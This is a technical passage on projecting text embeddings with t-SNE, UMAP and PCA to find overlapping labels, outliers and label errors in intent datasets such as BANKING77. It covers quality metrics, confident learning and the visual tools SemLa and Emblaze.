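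They also showed that almost identical data can give very different maps. They started with 200 points, all equally far apart, and changed the distances by at most about 1%. t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the changes.

A few badly placed points can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, then added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to one another, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained on the PCA map. With UMAP, a single added point disrupted the map less, but several could still change the shape of the clusters.

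The researchers repeated the test on 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, using embeddings of 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They made 220 extra points by averaging cluster centres with randomly chosen articles. Adding these points halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE map. The points were designed to disrupt the map, and an ordinary batch of customer messages is unlikely to disrupt it as much. But vague messages that slightly resemble many others might have a milder effect. A practitioner can look for them by counting how often each text appears among other texts' nearest neighbours.

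### Where t-SNE puts a text that is far from everything

Bergam and colleagues also added 1,100 points far outside the BBC data, about one for every two articles. The five clusters stayed intact, so the map showed little sign of the outliers.

t-SNE draws even a completely isolated text near others because its first step gives each text affinities to the other texts that sum to 1, however far away they are. The isolated text is therefore still attracted to its nearest neighbours.

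Bergam and colleagues measured how far each outlier stands apart with a number $\alpha$, roughly the gap between it and all the other points divided by the diameter of those other points. They proved that with many points, no finished t-SNE map can have an $\alpha$ above about 3.27, even if $\alpha$ is a thousand in the original data. In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2 in the maps. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP also hid outliers, and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE left them at the edge.

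PCA has the opposite weakness. When the researchers added outliers to data with two clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA map. This happens because PCA uses the directions with the most spread, and a few extreme points can account for most of that spread.

### Which method suits which question

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers published since 2008 and identifies seven tasks for which researchers use projections. It draws on earlier benchmarks and user studies to judge which methods suit each task. MDS (multidimensional scaling), in the table below, places points so that the distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible.

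| Task | What a practitioner might ask | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which texts are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Does this text belong to that cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are these two texts? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability | How well separated are these labels? | PCA, MDS |
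| Cluster distance | Which two groups are closest? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density | Which group varies most? | PCA, MDS |

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, often for tasks in the lower half of the table. In 44% of the papers there was no stated reason for the choice of method. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the map was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated groups. People who do this are selecting for exactly the feature that t-SNE exaggerates.

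PCA and MDS work poorly for a map of many labels, although they are the table's recommended methods for class separability, which includes finding overlapping labels.

Both methods blurred the Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, and MDS blurred them most. In high dimensions most distances are nearly equal, and no flat map can reproduce that. Jeon and colleagues also note that t-SNE and UMAP show how much labels are mixed and exaggerate only the distance between them. So t-SNE is reasonable for finding labels that may overlap, but not for judging how far apart two labels are. The table is also coarse in that it omits settings such as perplexity, because almost none of the papers reported them.

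The entry for outliers seems to contradict Bergam and colleagues, who call t-SNE the wrong tool for detecting them. The entry rests mainly on an earlier user study, in which people identified outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both findings can hold because "outlier" covers two situations. A "failed top-up" query that sits among queries about exchange rates has close neighbours, so t-SNE draws it beside them and its colour stands out. But t-SNE also draws a query unlike anything else in the data beside some cluster, even though it has no close neighbours. To find such isolated queries, it is safer to compute each text's distance to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour in the embedding space and sort the texts by that distance.

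### Counting the neighbours lost and gained

*Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a projection can get a text's $k$ nearest neighbours wrong. A missing neighbour is among the $k$ nearest only in the embedding space, and a false neighbour is among them only on the map.

Trustworthiness measures the harm from false neighbours, and continuity the harm from missing ones:

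$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in F_i}\big(r_{ij}-k\big)$$

$$C = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in M_i}\big(\hat{r}_{ij}-k\big)$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of false neighbours of text $i$ and $M_i$ is the set of missing ones. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the closest text to $i$ in the embedding space, 2 if it is the next closest, and so on, and $\hat{r}_{ij}$ is the same rank on the map. A false neighbour that ranks far from $i$ in the embedding space therefore adds a larger penalty than one that only just misses being a true neighbour.

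Take six queries and $k=2$. A, B and C have the label "failed top-up", and D, E and F have "reverted top-up". In the embedding space, the others rank B, C, D, E, F by closeness to A. On the map, they rank B, E, C, D, F. A has lost C, which is now third, and gained E, which is really fourth. Suppose the other five queries keep both their neighbours. The fraction in front of the sums is $2/(6\times2\times5) = 1/30$, so

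$$T = 1-\frac{4-2}{30}\approx 0.93, \qquad C = 1-\frac{3-2}{30}\approx 0.97.$$

Both scores look excellent, but one of A's two neighbours is now a "reverted top-up" query, so a practitioner might see an overlap that the embeddings don't have. A large map with its points placed at random scores about 0.5, not 0. A map can average 0.9 and still have one badly drawn area, so it helps to average the errors for each label separately.

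### Checking whether the labels look too separate

Pulling labels apart on the map raises their silhouette score, even if the labels overlap in the embedding space. Many people judge projections by this score. *Classes are not Clusters* proposes two measures that compare the map with the original embeddings.

For every pair of labels $a$ and $b$, the program computes a separation score from 0 to 1, once in the embedding space ($S_{ab}$) and once on the map ($\hat{S}_{ab}$). It then averages the losses and the gains in separation over all pairs:

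$$\text{Label-Trustworthiness} = 1-\operatorname{avg}_{a<b}\,\max\big(S_{ab}-\hat{S}_{ab},\,0\big)$$

$$\text{Label-Continuity} = 1-\operatorname{avg}_{a<b}\,\max\big(\hat{S}_{ab}-S_{ab},\,0\big)$$

Low Label-Trustworthiness means that labels look more mixed on the map than they are in the embeddings, and low Label-Continuity means that they look more separate. t-SNE is more likely to make the second error.

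The silhouette score is unsuitable as the separation score here because adding a constant to every distance changes it, and distances in high dimensions tend to contain such a constant. The paper recommends two alternatives. One counts the texts that are closer to the other label's centre than to their own label's. The other, an adjusted Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the spread within labels with the distance between their centres.

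In one test, the researchers gradually moved six groups in 100 dimensions towards each other but kept the map fixed, with the groups shown as six separate discs. The map's silhouette score therefore stayed the same, while Label-Continuity fell. The Calinski–Harabasz version of Label-Continuity gives more warning, because it fell early, whereas the version that counts texts fell only just before the groups coincided.

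With many labels, large errors in a few pairs barely change the average. If a projection exaggerates the separation of 30 pairs of BANKING77 labels by 0.3 each and draws the other 2,896 pairs correctly, Label-Continuity is still 0.997. Those 30 pairs may be the ones the practitioner is looking for, so a list of the pairs with the largest differences is more useful than the overall score.

### Texts that could go in two places

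Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, worked out a way to test single points. Their LOO-map (for "leave-one-out") freezes all the points on a finished map, adds one text with embedding $x$ and finds the position $y$ where the projection's loss $L$ is lowest:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_{y} L(y;x)$$

In one experiment, a point $x$ moved in a straight line from the centre of one generated group to the centre of another that overlapped it. Its position on the t-SNE map did not change smoothly but jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way along. A text halfway between two labels can therefore appear on the map to belong clearly to one of them.

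The perturbation score finds texts near such a jump. The program shifts a text's embedding by a chosen length $\lambda$ along each of the data's three main directions $e_1, e_2, e_3$, forwards and backwards, and records the largest movement on the map:

$$\max_{e\in\{\pm e_1,\pm e_2,\pm e_3\}}\lVert f_i(x_i+\lambda e)-y_i\rVert$$

Here $f_i$ is the LOO-map with text $i$ as the one that can move.

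The singularity score helps identify small clusters that are artifacts of t-SNE. For text $i$, it equals $1/\lambda_{\min}(H_i)$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the text's position on the map and $\lambda_{\min}(H_i)$ is its smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is close to zero, the loss is almost flat in some direction, and a tiny change in the embedding can move the point far across the map. When the perplexity is too low, high scores appear all over the map. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling steeply, but not much further, because a very high perplexity can merge real clusters.

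The perturbation score was tested on 2,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 pictures of textures, using an image classifier trained only on the photographs' categories. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Within those clusters, the score ranked a texture above a photograph about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also correlated with the classifier's uncertainty, at 0.49 to 0.64. The score therefore helps identify which points to distrust, but it misses many of them. The method isn't specific to images, though its accuracy on text could differ.

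The method assumes that adding one text hardly moves the others. When Liu and colleagues tested this, the positions changed by only 3% to 7%, but the test added ordinary points and started the second run from the finished map, which favours a small change. In Bergam and colleagues' work, a single point ruined the map. The assumption is probably safe for typical texts but unsafe when one text is close to all the others.

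Computing the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop. At that rate, BANKING77's 3,080 test queries would take 30 hours. Shortcuts reduced the average to 0.47 seconds per point, or about 24 minutes for all the queries. Computing singularity scores for 5,000 points took 16 seconds.

### How much the map changes from run to run

t-SNE has a reputation for being unstable. Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, tested this on text. They drew 38,941 maps of three text collections, using six ways of representing the texts and four projections: t-SNE, UMAP, MDS and self-organising maps, which place texts on a grid. They then compared 42,817 pairs of maps that differed only in the seed, in one setting, or in small random changes to the word counts.

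t-SNE came out best overall. Its neighbourhoods were by far the most stable when the seed changed, and it was also the least sensitive to its settings, of which perplexity mattered most. UMAP's neighbourhoods changed more with its settings, but its broad layout was the most stable under a new seed. When the word counts changed, t-SNE maps of BERT embeddings reflected the change best. The researchers recommend t-SNE and say that their results contradict the common view of it.

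But their measures ignore rotation, so two maps could count as identical even if one was upside down. Someone comparing them by eye would still have to find every label again. The collections also had 4, 7 and 20 categories, and their texts were mostly much longer than a bank customer's query. The BERT models were not fine-tuned for those categories. The results may be less stable with 77 similar labels.

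A pattern that appears under every seed can still be an exaggeration, because an impostor dataset gives the same t-SNE map as the real one every time. If a pattern disappears under a new seed, it is almost certainly not worth pursuing.

### Other projections, and labels as input

Several newer methods are designed to keep more of the broad layout. densMAP is a version of UMAP that also preserves the density of each area, so a label with varied wording should look more spread out than one with uniform wording. UMATO and PaCMAP are meant to preserve the distances between clusters better than UMAP does. Jeon and colleagues consider such methods a good choice when both the neighbourhoods and the broad layout matter. Five of the eight specialists they interviewed said people fall back on t-SNE and UMAP because the software for the alternatives is harder to find and run.

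Some projections use the labels to find a layout that separates them. Linear discriminant analysis does this, and UMAP's standard software has an option for it. These projections are a poor choice for finding overlaps because they can separate labels that the embeddings do not. For example, two BANKING77 labels have 80 test queries between them, and each query's embedding has 1,024 numbers. With so many dimensions and so few points, there is nearly always a direction that separates the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. If it's unclear whether a tool uses the labels, you can shuffle them and draw the map again. Any separation that remains comes from the projection.

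### A procedure for drawing the map

1. Choose the perplexity before colouring the points by label, using trustworthiness, continuity and, if time allows, singularity scores. This removes the temptation to keep adjusting until the labels look tidy.
2. Draw all the texts with t-SNE, starting from the PCA positions. Then draw a PCA map of any two or three labels that look mixed or suspiciously far apart. t-SNE tends to exaggerate gaps and PCA to exaggerate overlaps, so they check each other. UMAP is a weaker check on t-SNE because it shares most of its faults.
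3. Repeat the t-SNE map with about five seeds and random starting positions, and keep only the patterns that return. Repeating it from the PCA positions is not much of a test, since the same start makes the maps agree.
4. Compute the separation of every pair of labels in the embedding space and on the map, and list the pairs that differ most.
5. Find isolated texts from their distances in the embedding space, and mark them on the map.
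6. Print the method, settings and scores beside the map. A caption might read: "t-SNE, perplexity 30, PCA start, 3,080 test queries; trustworthiness 0.96 and continuity 0.94 for 10 neighbours; Label-Continuity 0.98, with 25 pairs of labels drawn much too far apart" (invented figures).

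## Reading neighbourhoods, overlaps and outliers

Five patterns on a map are worth checking: two labels side by side, two labels mixed together, one label split into several groups, a single text among another label's texts, and a text far from all others. Each pattern has several possible causes, which need different fixes. Two labels may overlap because their definitions are vague, because annotators confused them, because the classifier never learned to distinguish them, or because the projection made them overlap on the map. Three checks in the embedding space help tell these causes apart.

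### Three checks in the embedding space

The simplest check is the share of a text's $k$ nearest neighbours that have the same gold label as the text:

$$a_k(i) = \frac{\text{neighbours of } i \text{ with the gold label of } i}{k}$$

For BANKING77's test set, which has 40 queries per label, $k=10$ is reasonable. If a label has fewer than $k+1$ texts, none of them can score 1. In the banking dialogues of *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023), one label has 243 texts and another has only three, so no text with the rarer label could score above 0.2. If the labels were random, only 1.3% of a BANKING77 query's neighbours would share its label, so even a score of 0.3 is far above chance and means the embedding contains a lot of information about the label.

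The second check compares the distance between two labels' centres (their average embeddings) with the spread of their texts. It's tempting to measure the spread as the average distance from a text to its own centre, but this goes wrong in high dimensions. Suppose the centres are 1 apart, and the texts vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,000 directions. A typical text is then about 3.2 from its own centre, so the labels seem to overlap completely. Along the line that joins the centres, however, the standard deviation is only 0.1, and the labels are ten standard deviations apart. It is better to measure along that line:

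$$d_{ab} = \frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of label $a$'s positions on the line. If the positions follow a bell curve, about 2% of each label's texts lie beyond the midpoint when $d_{ab}=4$, and about 31% when $d_{ab}=1$. The line should come from one half of the texts and the positions from the other half, because otherwise even two random groups of 40 texts will look well separated.

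The third check compares a text's gold label with its predicted label and with the most common label among its neighbours. In the table, A and B are any two labels.

| Gold | Predicted | Most neighbours | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | An ordinary text | None |
| A | B | B | A wrong gold label, or a difference that the embedding has lost | Read the text against both definitions |
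| A | B | A | A mistake by the classification head, often a narrow one | Compare the scores for A and B |
| A | A | B | An unusual text that the classifier got right, or neighbours with wrong labels | Read the neighbours |
| A | B | No majority | Several overlapping labels, or a text that fits none | Check how far away the neighbours are |

In the second row, the prediction and the neighbours both count against the gold label, but they aren't independent evidence, because both depend on the same embedding. A second opinion has to come from elsewhere, such as an annotator who can't see the gold label. A language model can also help. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) looked at summaries that language models and crowd workers rated differently. The more confident the models were, the more often an expert's rating was closer to theirs.

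### A text that looks safe only on the map

In an invented example, a query has the gold label "reverted top-up". On the t-SNE map, 9 of its 10 nearest neighbours have the same label, so it seems to lie well inside that label. In the embedding space, only 3 of its 10 nearest neighbours are "reverted top-up", while 6 are "failed top-up" and 1 is "pending top-up".

Only one of the query's ten nearest neighbours on the map has a different label, compared with seven of the ten in the embedding space. At least six of those seven are therefore missing from the map's ten, and "reverted top-up" queries from outside the ten nearest in the embedding space have taken their places. This can happen when a text lies between two labels and t-SNE draws it inside one of them.

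The practitioner can then try a larger $k$. If 12 of the 20 nearest neighbours are "reverted top-up", the query is at the edge of its own label, and a few "failed top-up" queries happen to be slightly closer. If only 4 are, the query lies among the "failed top-up" queries. If the classifier predicted "failed top-up", the query belongs in the second row of the table and somebody should read it. If it predicted "reverted top-up", it was right, but it could easily get a similar query wrong.

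A program can compute both shares for every text and sort the texts by the difference. Texts with a high share on the map but a low one in the embedding space are in overlaps that the map hides. Texts with the opposite pattern are in overlaps that the projection created.

### Gold colours and predicted colours

Colouring the map's points by gold label shows how the annotators' labels are spread over the classifier's space. Switching to predicted labels leaves the points in place and shows how the classifier divides up that space.

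A map coloured by predicted label nearly always looks tidier than one coloured by true label, because the classifier computes a text's label from the same embedding that determines its position. Someone who sees only the predicted labels might conclude that the labels are easy to separate, even if the classifier mislabels many of the texts.

The points that change colour are the errors. With *DeepOpen*, 181 of the 3,080 test queries would change. If a whole patch changes from one label to another, the errors probably have a common cause, such as a kind of request that was missing from the training data. Isolated changes are more likely to come from unrelated mistakes or wrong gold labels. If the changes between two labels go both ways, the labels are hard to tell apart. If nearly all of them go from label A to label B, the classifier predicts B too often.

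SemLa lists a classifier's errors by gold label, to show which labels it missed most often, and by predicted label, to show which it wrongly assigned most often. When Battogtokh and colleagues examined a BANKING77 classifier, "compromised card" was the label missed most often, with 3.7% of the errors. Among the labels most often wrongly assigned, "top-up by card charge" was one of two with 3.2%. If the errors were spread evenly over the 77 labels, each would have 1.3%.

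No one can tell 77 colours apart, so SemLa groups similar labels and gives each group one colour. This hides the errors that matter most in fine-grained classification. If "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" share a colour, a query stays the same colour when the classifier mistakes one label for the other. To see such errors, the practitioner has to select a few labels and give each its own colour or shape.

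### Two labels side by side

Two labels that touch on the map without mixing may be close in meaning, or they may be neighbours by accident, since t-SNE does not preserve the distances between clusters well. Comparing the distance between their centres in the embedding space with their distances to other labels shows which is the case.

If the labels really are close, this isn't necessarily a problem, because two labels can be separable without any empty space between them, as Jeon and colleagues note. The practitioner should look at held-out texts near the border. If the neighbours of these texts mostly share their labels and the classifier gets them right, there is nothing to repair. If the errors cluster along the border, more borderline training texts may help.

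### Two labels mixed together

If two labels are mixed on the map but have a high neighbour share and a high $d_{ab}$ in the embedding space, the projection has caused the overlap. If they are mixed in the embedding space too, the cause is either the classifier or the labels. A second map made with general-purpose embeddings gives some indication of which it is, but human judgement is a better test.

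Two people who know the label definitions but can't see the gold labels can each label 50 texts from the mixed area. If they often disagree with each other, the definitions are ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the gold labels, the annotation is at fault. If they also agree with the gold labels, readers can tell the labels apart but the classifier hasn't learned to.

Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some of BANKING77's labels, including the two for top-ups, partially overlap. A text can also contain two requests. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* describes a customer who wants to close a savings account and move the remaining money to a checking account, which fits one label for closing accounts and another for transfers. If each text can have only one label, either is defensible, and the text's embedding will probably fall between the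 two.

### One label in several pieces

t-SNE sometimes breaks up a label that is in one piece in the embedding space. To check for this, take the texts in one piece and find their nearest neighbours in the embedding space. If many of those neighbours are in the other piece, the gap is an artefact.

A real division within a label can be harmless. Customers may, for example, ask for the same thing with a short command or a long complaint, and if the classifier recognises both, the label can stay as it is. The division may also come from different sources, such as two groups of annotators who read the definition differently. A practitioner who has stored the source of each text can check this by colouring the map by source.

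A label that forms two separate groups on the map may cover two different requests. Reading ten texts from each group is usually enough to find out. If the bank would reply differently to the two groups, they should have different labels.

A label whose texts form separate clusters also makes the second check unreliable, because the label's centre may lie where there are no texts. The neighbour share doesn't have this problem.

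### A single text among another label's texts

An isolated dot of the wrong colour is a typical sign of an annotation mistake, but the text may also contain a misleading word or two requests. The table above shows what to check once you have confirmed from the neighbour share that the text really lies there.

Sometimes the training data contain direct evidence of a labelling error. *AutoNLU* (2021), a system for finding the causes of errors in language-understanding software, treats a gold label as suspect when the text also occurs word for word in the training set with a different label and the classifier is at least 90% confident in its prediction. According to the paper, labelling errors are a surprisingly common cause of bugs. One reason is that companies often change their label sets faster than their guidelines, so an annotator may be correctly following an old definition.

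The rule only catches exact repeats. A neighbour search also catches repeats with slightly different wording, but it produces more false alarms.

### A text far from everything

t-SNE can't draw an isolated text far from all the others, so these texts have to come from a list sorted by distance in the embedding space. *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (2019) ranks texts by their distance from the average embedding and divides the outliers into two kinds. Errors are texts with the wrong label, which harm the classifier. Unique samples are correct texts with unusual wording or content, which make it more robust. Deleting all outliers would remove both. The distance from the average also has a weakness when a label is in several pieces, because every text in a small piece then looks like an outlier. The distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour avoids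 this as long as the piece has more than ten texts.

A third kind of outlier fits none of the labels. Benchmark datasets contain few of these because people have already cleaned the data, but raw conversations contain many. In the banking dialogues of *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues*, 2,325 texts, or 63%, matched no label, and most of these were everyday conversation.

Texts that fit none of the labels are not always far from the others in the classifier's own embedding space. Fine-tuning trains the encoder to sort everything into the known labels, so it may place a request for a mortgage beside questions about cards. A general-purpose embedding model has had no such training, so its distances can provide a useful second list of outliers. An outlier is a rare phrasing if a person can find a label that fits it, and outside the label set otherwise.

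### Finding wrong labels without a map

Confident learning is a method for finding wrong labels from a classifier's probabilities alone (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*).

1. Split the data into, say, ten parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other nine and compute its probabilities for the texts it has not seen.
2. For each label $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of $j$ among the texts $X_j$ that have $j$ as their gold label:

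$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat{p}(j;x)$$

3. For each text, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If this label differs from the gold label, flag the text.
4. Count the flagged texts for each pair of gold and suggested labels, and sort them by the probability of the gold label minus the highest probability of any other label. The lowest values are the most suspicious.

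Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for "failed top-up" and 0.55 for "reverted top-up". A query with the gold label "failed top-up" gets a probability of 0.41 for that label and 0.57 for "reverted top-up". Because 0.57 is above the threshold for "reverted top-up", the method flags the query and suggests that label. Another query has the gold label "reverted top-up" and gets 0.60 for "failed top-up" and 0.38 for "reverted top-up". The classifier gets it wrong, but the method doesn't flag it, because 0.60 is below the 0.80 average for texts labelled "failed top-up". The thresholds therefore correct for labels that the classifier is generally too confident about.

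Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on small photographs in ten categories after giving 20% of them wrong labels. It found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the photographs it flagged were mislabelled. The method was less precise on real data. People checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found a problem with 58%, including images that showed several things and faults in the label set itself. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had crowd workers check the flagged items in ten widely used test sets, and 51% of those items had wrong labels. The flagged items are therefore candidates for a person to check.

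The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, but in fine-grained data borderline texts are surely more likely to get wrong labels than clear ones. If annotators always make the same mistake, the classifier learns it and gives the wrong label a high probability, so the method misses the error. The method also inherits the classifier's weaknesses. In a test on Amazon reviews, it flagged sarcastic reviews whose star ratings were correct because it relied on a simple word-based classifier.

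### Label errors in BANKING77

In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) started from their own classifier, which did unexpectedly badly on several labels. It gave the same label to texts with up to sixteen different gold labels. They then searched the 10,003 training queries for wrong labels in two ways.

They first applied confident learning, using a classifier built on general-purpose embeddings. This flagged 965 queries across 75 of the 77 labels. Labels about transfers and top-ups had the most flagged queries, including 24 each for "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up".

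Second, they looked for pairs of queries with a cosine similarity above 0.85 but different gold labels. This flagged 590 queries under 49 labels, with the most (42) under "card arrival". For example, "How long will it take for me to get my card?" has the label "card arrival", while a query about how long a new card takes to come has the label "card delivery estimate".

Together the two methods flagged 1,428 queries, or 14% of the training set. Only 127 were flagged by both, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share. The two methods suggested the same new label for 80 of those.

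Some of the flagged labels are plainly wrong. For example, the query "how many days processing new card?" is labelled "contactless not working". But the similarity method doesn't show which of two conflicting labels is wrong, and it will also flag pairs of queries that differ in one important detail. Ying and Thomas didn't check all the candidates by hand. If half of the 965 labels flagged by confident learning were wrong, as in the ten test sets, about 5% of the training queries would be mislabelled.

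Test scores also suggest that 14% is too high, at least for the test set. *DeepOpen* lists six systems that score between 93.86% and 94.94% on it. If 14% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect classifier would score about 86%. So either the test labels contain fewer errors, or many of the flagged labels are right, or the annotators' mistakes follow patterns that the systems have learned from the training data.

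Ying and Thomas removed all 1,428 flagged queries instead of correcting the labels. They then used cross-validation to compare classifiers trained and tested on the full data with ones trained and tested on the trimmed data. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. Groups formed by a program that didn't use the labels also matched the gold labels more closely, with the score rising from 0.634 to 0.686 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

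The higher accuracy doesn't show that cleaning the data produced a better classifier, because it also made the test easier. At 88.2%, the classifier got about 1,180 of the 10,003 queries wrong, and at 92.4% it got about 652 of the remaining 8,575 wrong. If it had originally got 528 of the 1,428 removed queries (37%) wrong, their removal alone would account for the whole improvement. That's quite plausible, because the researchers had selected most of those queries for having labels that a similar classifier disagreed with. A fair test would be to train one classifier on the original data and another on the cleaned data, then score both on the same hand-checked queries.

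Checking a random sample would give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen queries had wrong labels, the estimated rate would be 5%, give or take 2.5 points. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested more refined versions of this idea on 301,353 words from news articles, in which names were labelled and 1.2% of the labels were wrong. Its method typically reached its target precision after fewer than 300 checks.

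### What a map adds to the list

Confident learning's count of label pairs already reveals some faults in a label set. On ImageNet, for example, it revealed a duplicate swimsuit category. However, the count doesn't show where the flagged texts lie within a label.

Suppose it flags 24 queries under "failed top-up". If they are scattered over the label's area, they are probably individual mistakes, and someone has to judge them one by one. If 20 of them lie in one patch, they may all be about the same situation, such as a top-up that is still being processed, and one decision about the label's definition would settle all 20. The practitioner can also look at the unflagged queries in the same patch, since some may have the same fault but fall just short of the threshold.

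The map also helps find texts that fit no label. If the classifier spreads its probabilities thinly over many labels, no label reaches its threshold and confident learning skips the text. Several such texts close together on the map may mean that a label is missing.

### Choosing a repair

#### Relabel

Relabelling is the right repair when the definitions are clear and the annotators have misapplied them. Wrong labels between similar categories should be corrected first. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compared them with random wrong labels, using models that receive labelled examples in their prompt. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when 30% of the examples had random wrong labels, and by 7.0 points when the wrong labels came from the three most similar categories. Confusions between similar categories are also the mistakes that a map of many labels is best suited to finding.

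If more than a fifth of the labels are wrong, the cause is probably the guidelines rather than the annotators, according to *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025). In that case, new annotators would repeat the mistakes until someone rewrote the definitions.

Relabelling may not remove many errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared its gold labels with those of an independent labeller. The model was wrong on 39.9% of the 37 texts where the labels differed and on 12.2% of the others, but only 15 of its 140 errors were on those 37 texts. Counting a prediction as correct when it matched either labeller raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%.

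It's also important to check a random sample of the classifier's "correct" predictions as well as its errors, because this gives a fairer accuracy figure. If a bank rechecks only *DeepOpen*'s 181 errors and changes 60 gold labels in the classifier's favour, accuracy rises from 94.1% to 96.1%. But some of the 2,899 "correct" predictions may match a wrong gold label, and this review would miss them.

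#### Merge or split

Two labels are candidates for merging when people can't tell their texts apart and the bank would give the same reply to both. If the replies differ, the labels should stay separate and need clearer definitions, or the software should ask the customer a question.

Merging two labels either raises the measured accuracy or leaves it unchanged, because confusing them no longer counts as an error. If 12 of the 181 errors were between the two top-up labels, merging those labels would raise accuracy to 94.5% without any change to the classifier. To see whether retraining with the merged label helps, the practitioner should rescore the old classifier with the two labels combined and compare the retrained classifier's accuracy with that score.

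Splitting a label usually lowers accuracy because the classifier can confuse the new labels with each other, but it may still be worthwhile if customers get better replies. Each new label needs enough texts for training and testing, and someone has to reread all the texts under the old label, including those that fall between the new ones.

#### Add a label or collect more texts

A group of texts that fits no existing label may justify a new one if customers make that request often enough. Single texts that fit no label are more useful as examples for a general "none of these" label.

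If the labels are right but some phrasings are rare, the classifier needs more texts with those phrasings. In the 2019 work on outliers, crowd workers saw the unique samples as examples, so that they would write more varied texts. A language model can also write new texts, but they may end up closer to a neighbouring label. In *How DDAIR you?*, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) check for this by comparing each generated text with the centres of all the labels. If the nearest centre belongs to another label, they ask the language model for a new version and tell it which label to avoid.

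They also tried deleting the suspicious texts. With two real examples per BANKING77 label and texts generated by the model Mistral 7B, the classifier's average F1 score, a measure that combines missed texts and false alarms, was 56.6. Three rounds of rewriting brought it to between 56.7 and 57.2, depending on the embedding model, while deletion lowered it to between 48.4 and 51.1. On a hospital dataset with only eight labels, deletion raised the score from 62.2 to at least 68.0. When a dataset has many similar labels, a text close to the wrong centre may therefore still be worth keeping. This is another reason to read the flagged texts in BANKING77 before removing them.

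## Moving between the whole map and single texts

A map of BANKING77's test set has 3,080 points with 77 labels, which are too many to tell apart by colour. The queries total about 37,000 words and would take about two and a half hours to read. But deciding whether a gold label is wrong, or whether two labels really differ, nearly always requires reading some of the queries, so the practitioner needs a way to get from the whole map to the twenty or so that matter. Most tools either narrow down what is on the screen or summarise each area in words.

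### SemLa's map and lists

SemLa's full map shows each text as a circle in the colour of its label group. When the user zooms in, different shapes show which label each text has. When the user selects labels in the label list or the confusion table, SemLa draws an outline around each selected label's texts. One stray text can stretch an outline a long way, so two outlines may cross even when only one or two texts are out of place.

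Beside the map, SemLa ranks the labels, words and concepts in the texts on the screen, and it updates these lists whenever the user zooms or moves. Suppose a practitioner zooms in on a crowded patch of 60 queries, and the label list shows 31 "failed top-up", 24 "reverted top-up" and 5 "pending top-up" (invented figures). The patch is an overlap of two labels with a few texts from a third, which would be hard to see from the dots alone.

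The user can filter the map to show only the errors, only errors above or below a chosen level of confidence, or only texts with a certain label or concept. Confident errors are a good place to start, because they may well come from a wrong gold label or a misleading word. The user can also draw a loop around any group of points with a lasso tool and work with those alone. Clicking on a single point opens an explanation of the prediction for that text.

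A lasso selects texts by their position on the map, so it also picks up any that a projection such as t-SNE has wrongly placed in that area. Emblaze, the tool that Sivaraman and colleagues built for comparing embeddings, has a lasso but also lets the user select everything within a chosen distance of a text in the embedding space. It also draws lines from a text to its nearest neighbours in that space. If the lines run right across the map, the text's position is misleading.

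### Comparing two groups or two models

SemLa's comparison mode shows two maps side by side. They can show two groups of texts, such as texts with two different labels, or the texts that belong to a label and those the classifier assigned to it. They can also show the same texts embedded by two different models. The lists then separate the words, concepts and labels that are about equally likely in both groups from those more likely in one.

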